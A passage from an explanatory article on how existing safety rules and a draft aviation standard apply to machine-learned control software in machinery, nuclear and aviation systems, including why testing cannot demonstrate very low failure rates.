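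Unlike the aviation draft, the regulation thus leaves room for safety components that learn in service. But it requires that self-evolving control systems never cause a machine to act outside its defined task and range of movement. A conventional limit on movement could enforce this, whatever the network learned.

It is less clear how the list applies to a network with frozen parameters. A manufacturer could argue that such a network falls outside the list because it does not evolve in the ordinary sense of the word. But its behaviour still comes from machine learning, and a new release may behave quite differently from the last. A manufacturer would be wise to settle the question with an assessment body before designing the product around an exemption.

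### Old rules or new objectives

The strongest argument for applying existing rules unchanged is that the harm from a failure does not depend on how developers produced the software. If learned programs faced an easier test, a company whose hand-written program failed a rule could get around it by training a network instead. Existing rules are also already in force, while the aviation committee has worked since 2019 and still has only a draft standard. Many existing rules, such as those on version control, independent review and read-only memory, make as much sense for weights as for code.

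Other rules, such as those on traceability and structural coverage, provide little assurance when nobody wrote the program's logic. A conscientious regulator will notice this and ask for more evidence, but the developer has no written rule for what would be enough. The nuclear requirement to agree on a safety demonstration plan at the start of a project reduces this uncertainty for that project, but it doesn't help the next developer much unless the regulator publishes what it accepted.

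New objectives give developers that information in advance and direct their effort to the data, where many faults begin. But nobody yet has enough experience with the aviation objectives to know how reliably a team that meets them will produce a safe network. The committee evidently shares this concern, since it presents the level C ceiling as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

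The two approaches are partly compatible. The aviation draft keeps existing software standards and adds objectives only for the learned part. A nuclear operator could propose something similar in its safety demonstration plan, applying the existing rules to execution, tools and changes, and providing additional evidence for the data and the trained function. It is hard to determine how much that additional evidence can prove.

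Authorities expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the same formula as for the protection system, showing this through testing at 99% confidence would take about 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or more than 500,000 years on one simulator. No program, learned or hand-written, can be tested for that long, so authorities do not ask for it. For conventional software, they rely largely on evidence that people derived the design correctly from the requirements. A learned controller lacks this evidence, and measuring its performance cannot make up for the gap at such low failure rates. Mathematical proof might, if the network is small and engineers can write down its safety requirement.
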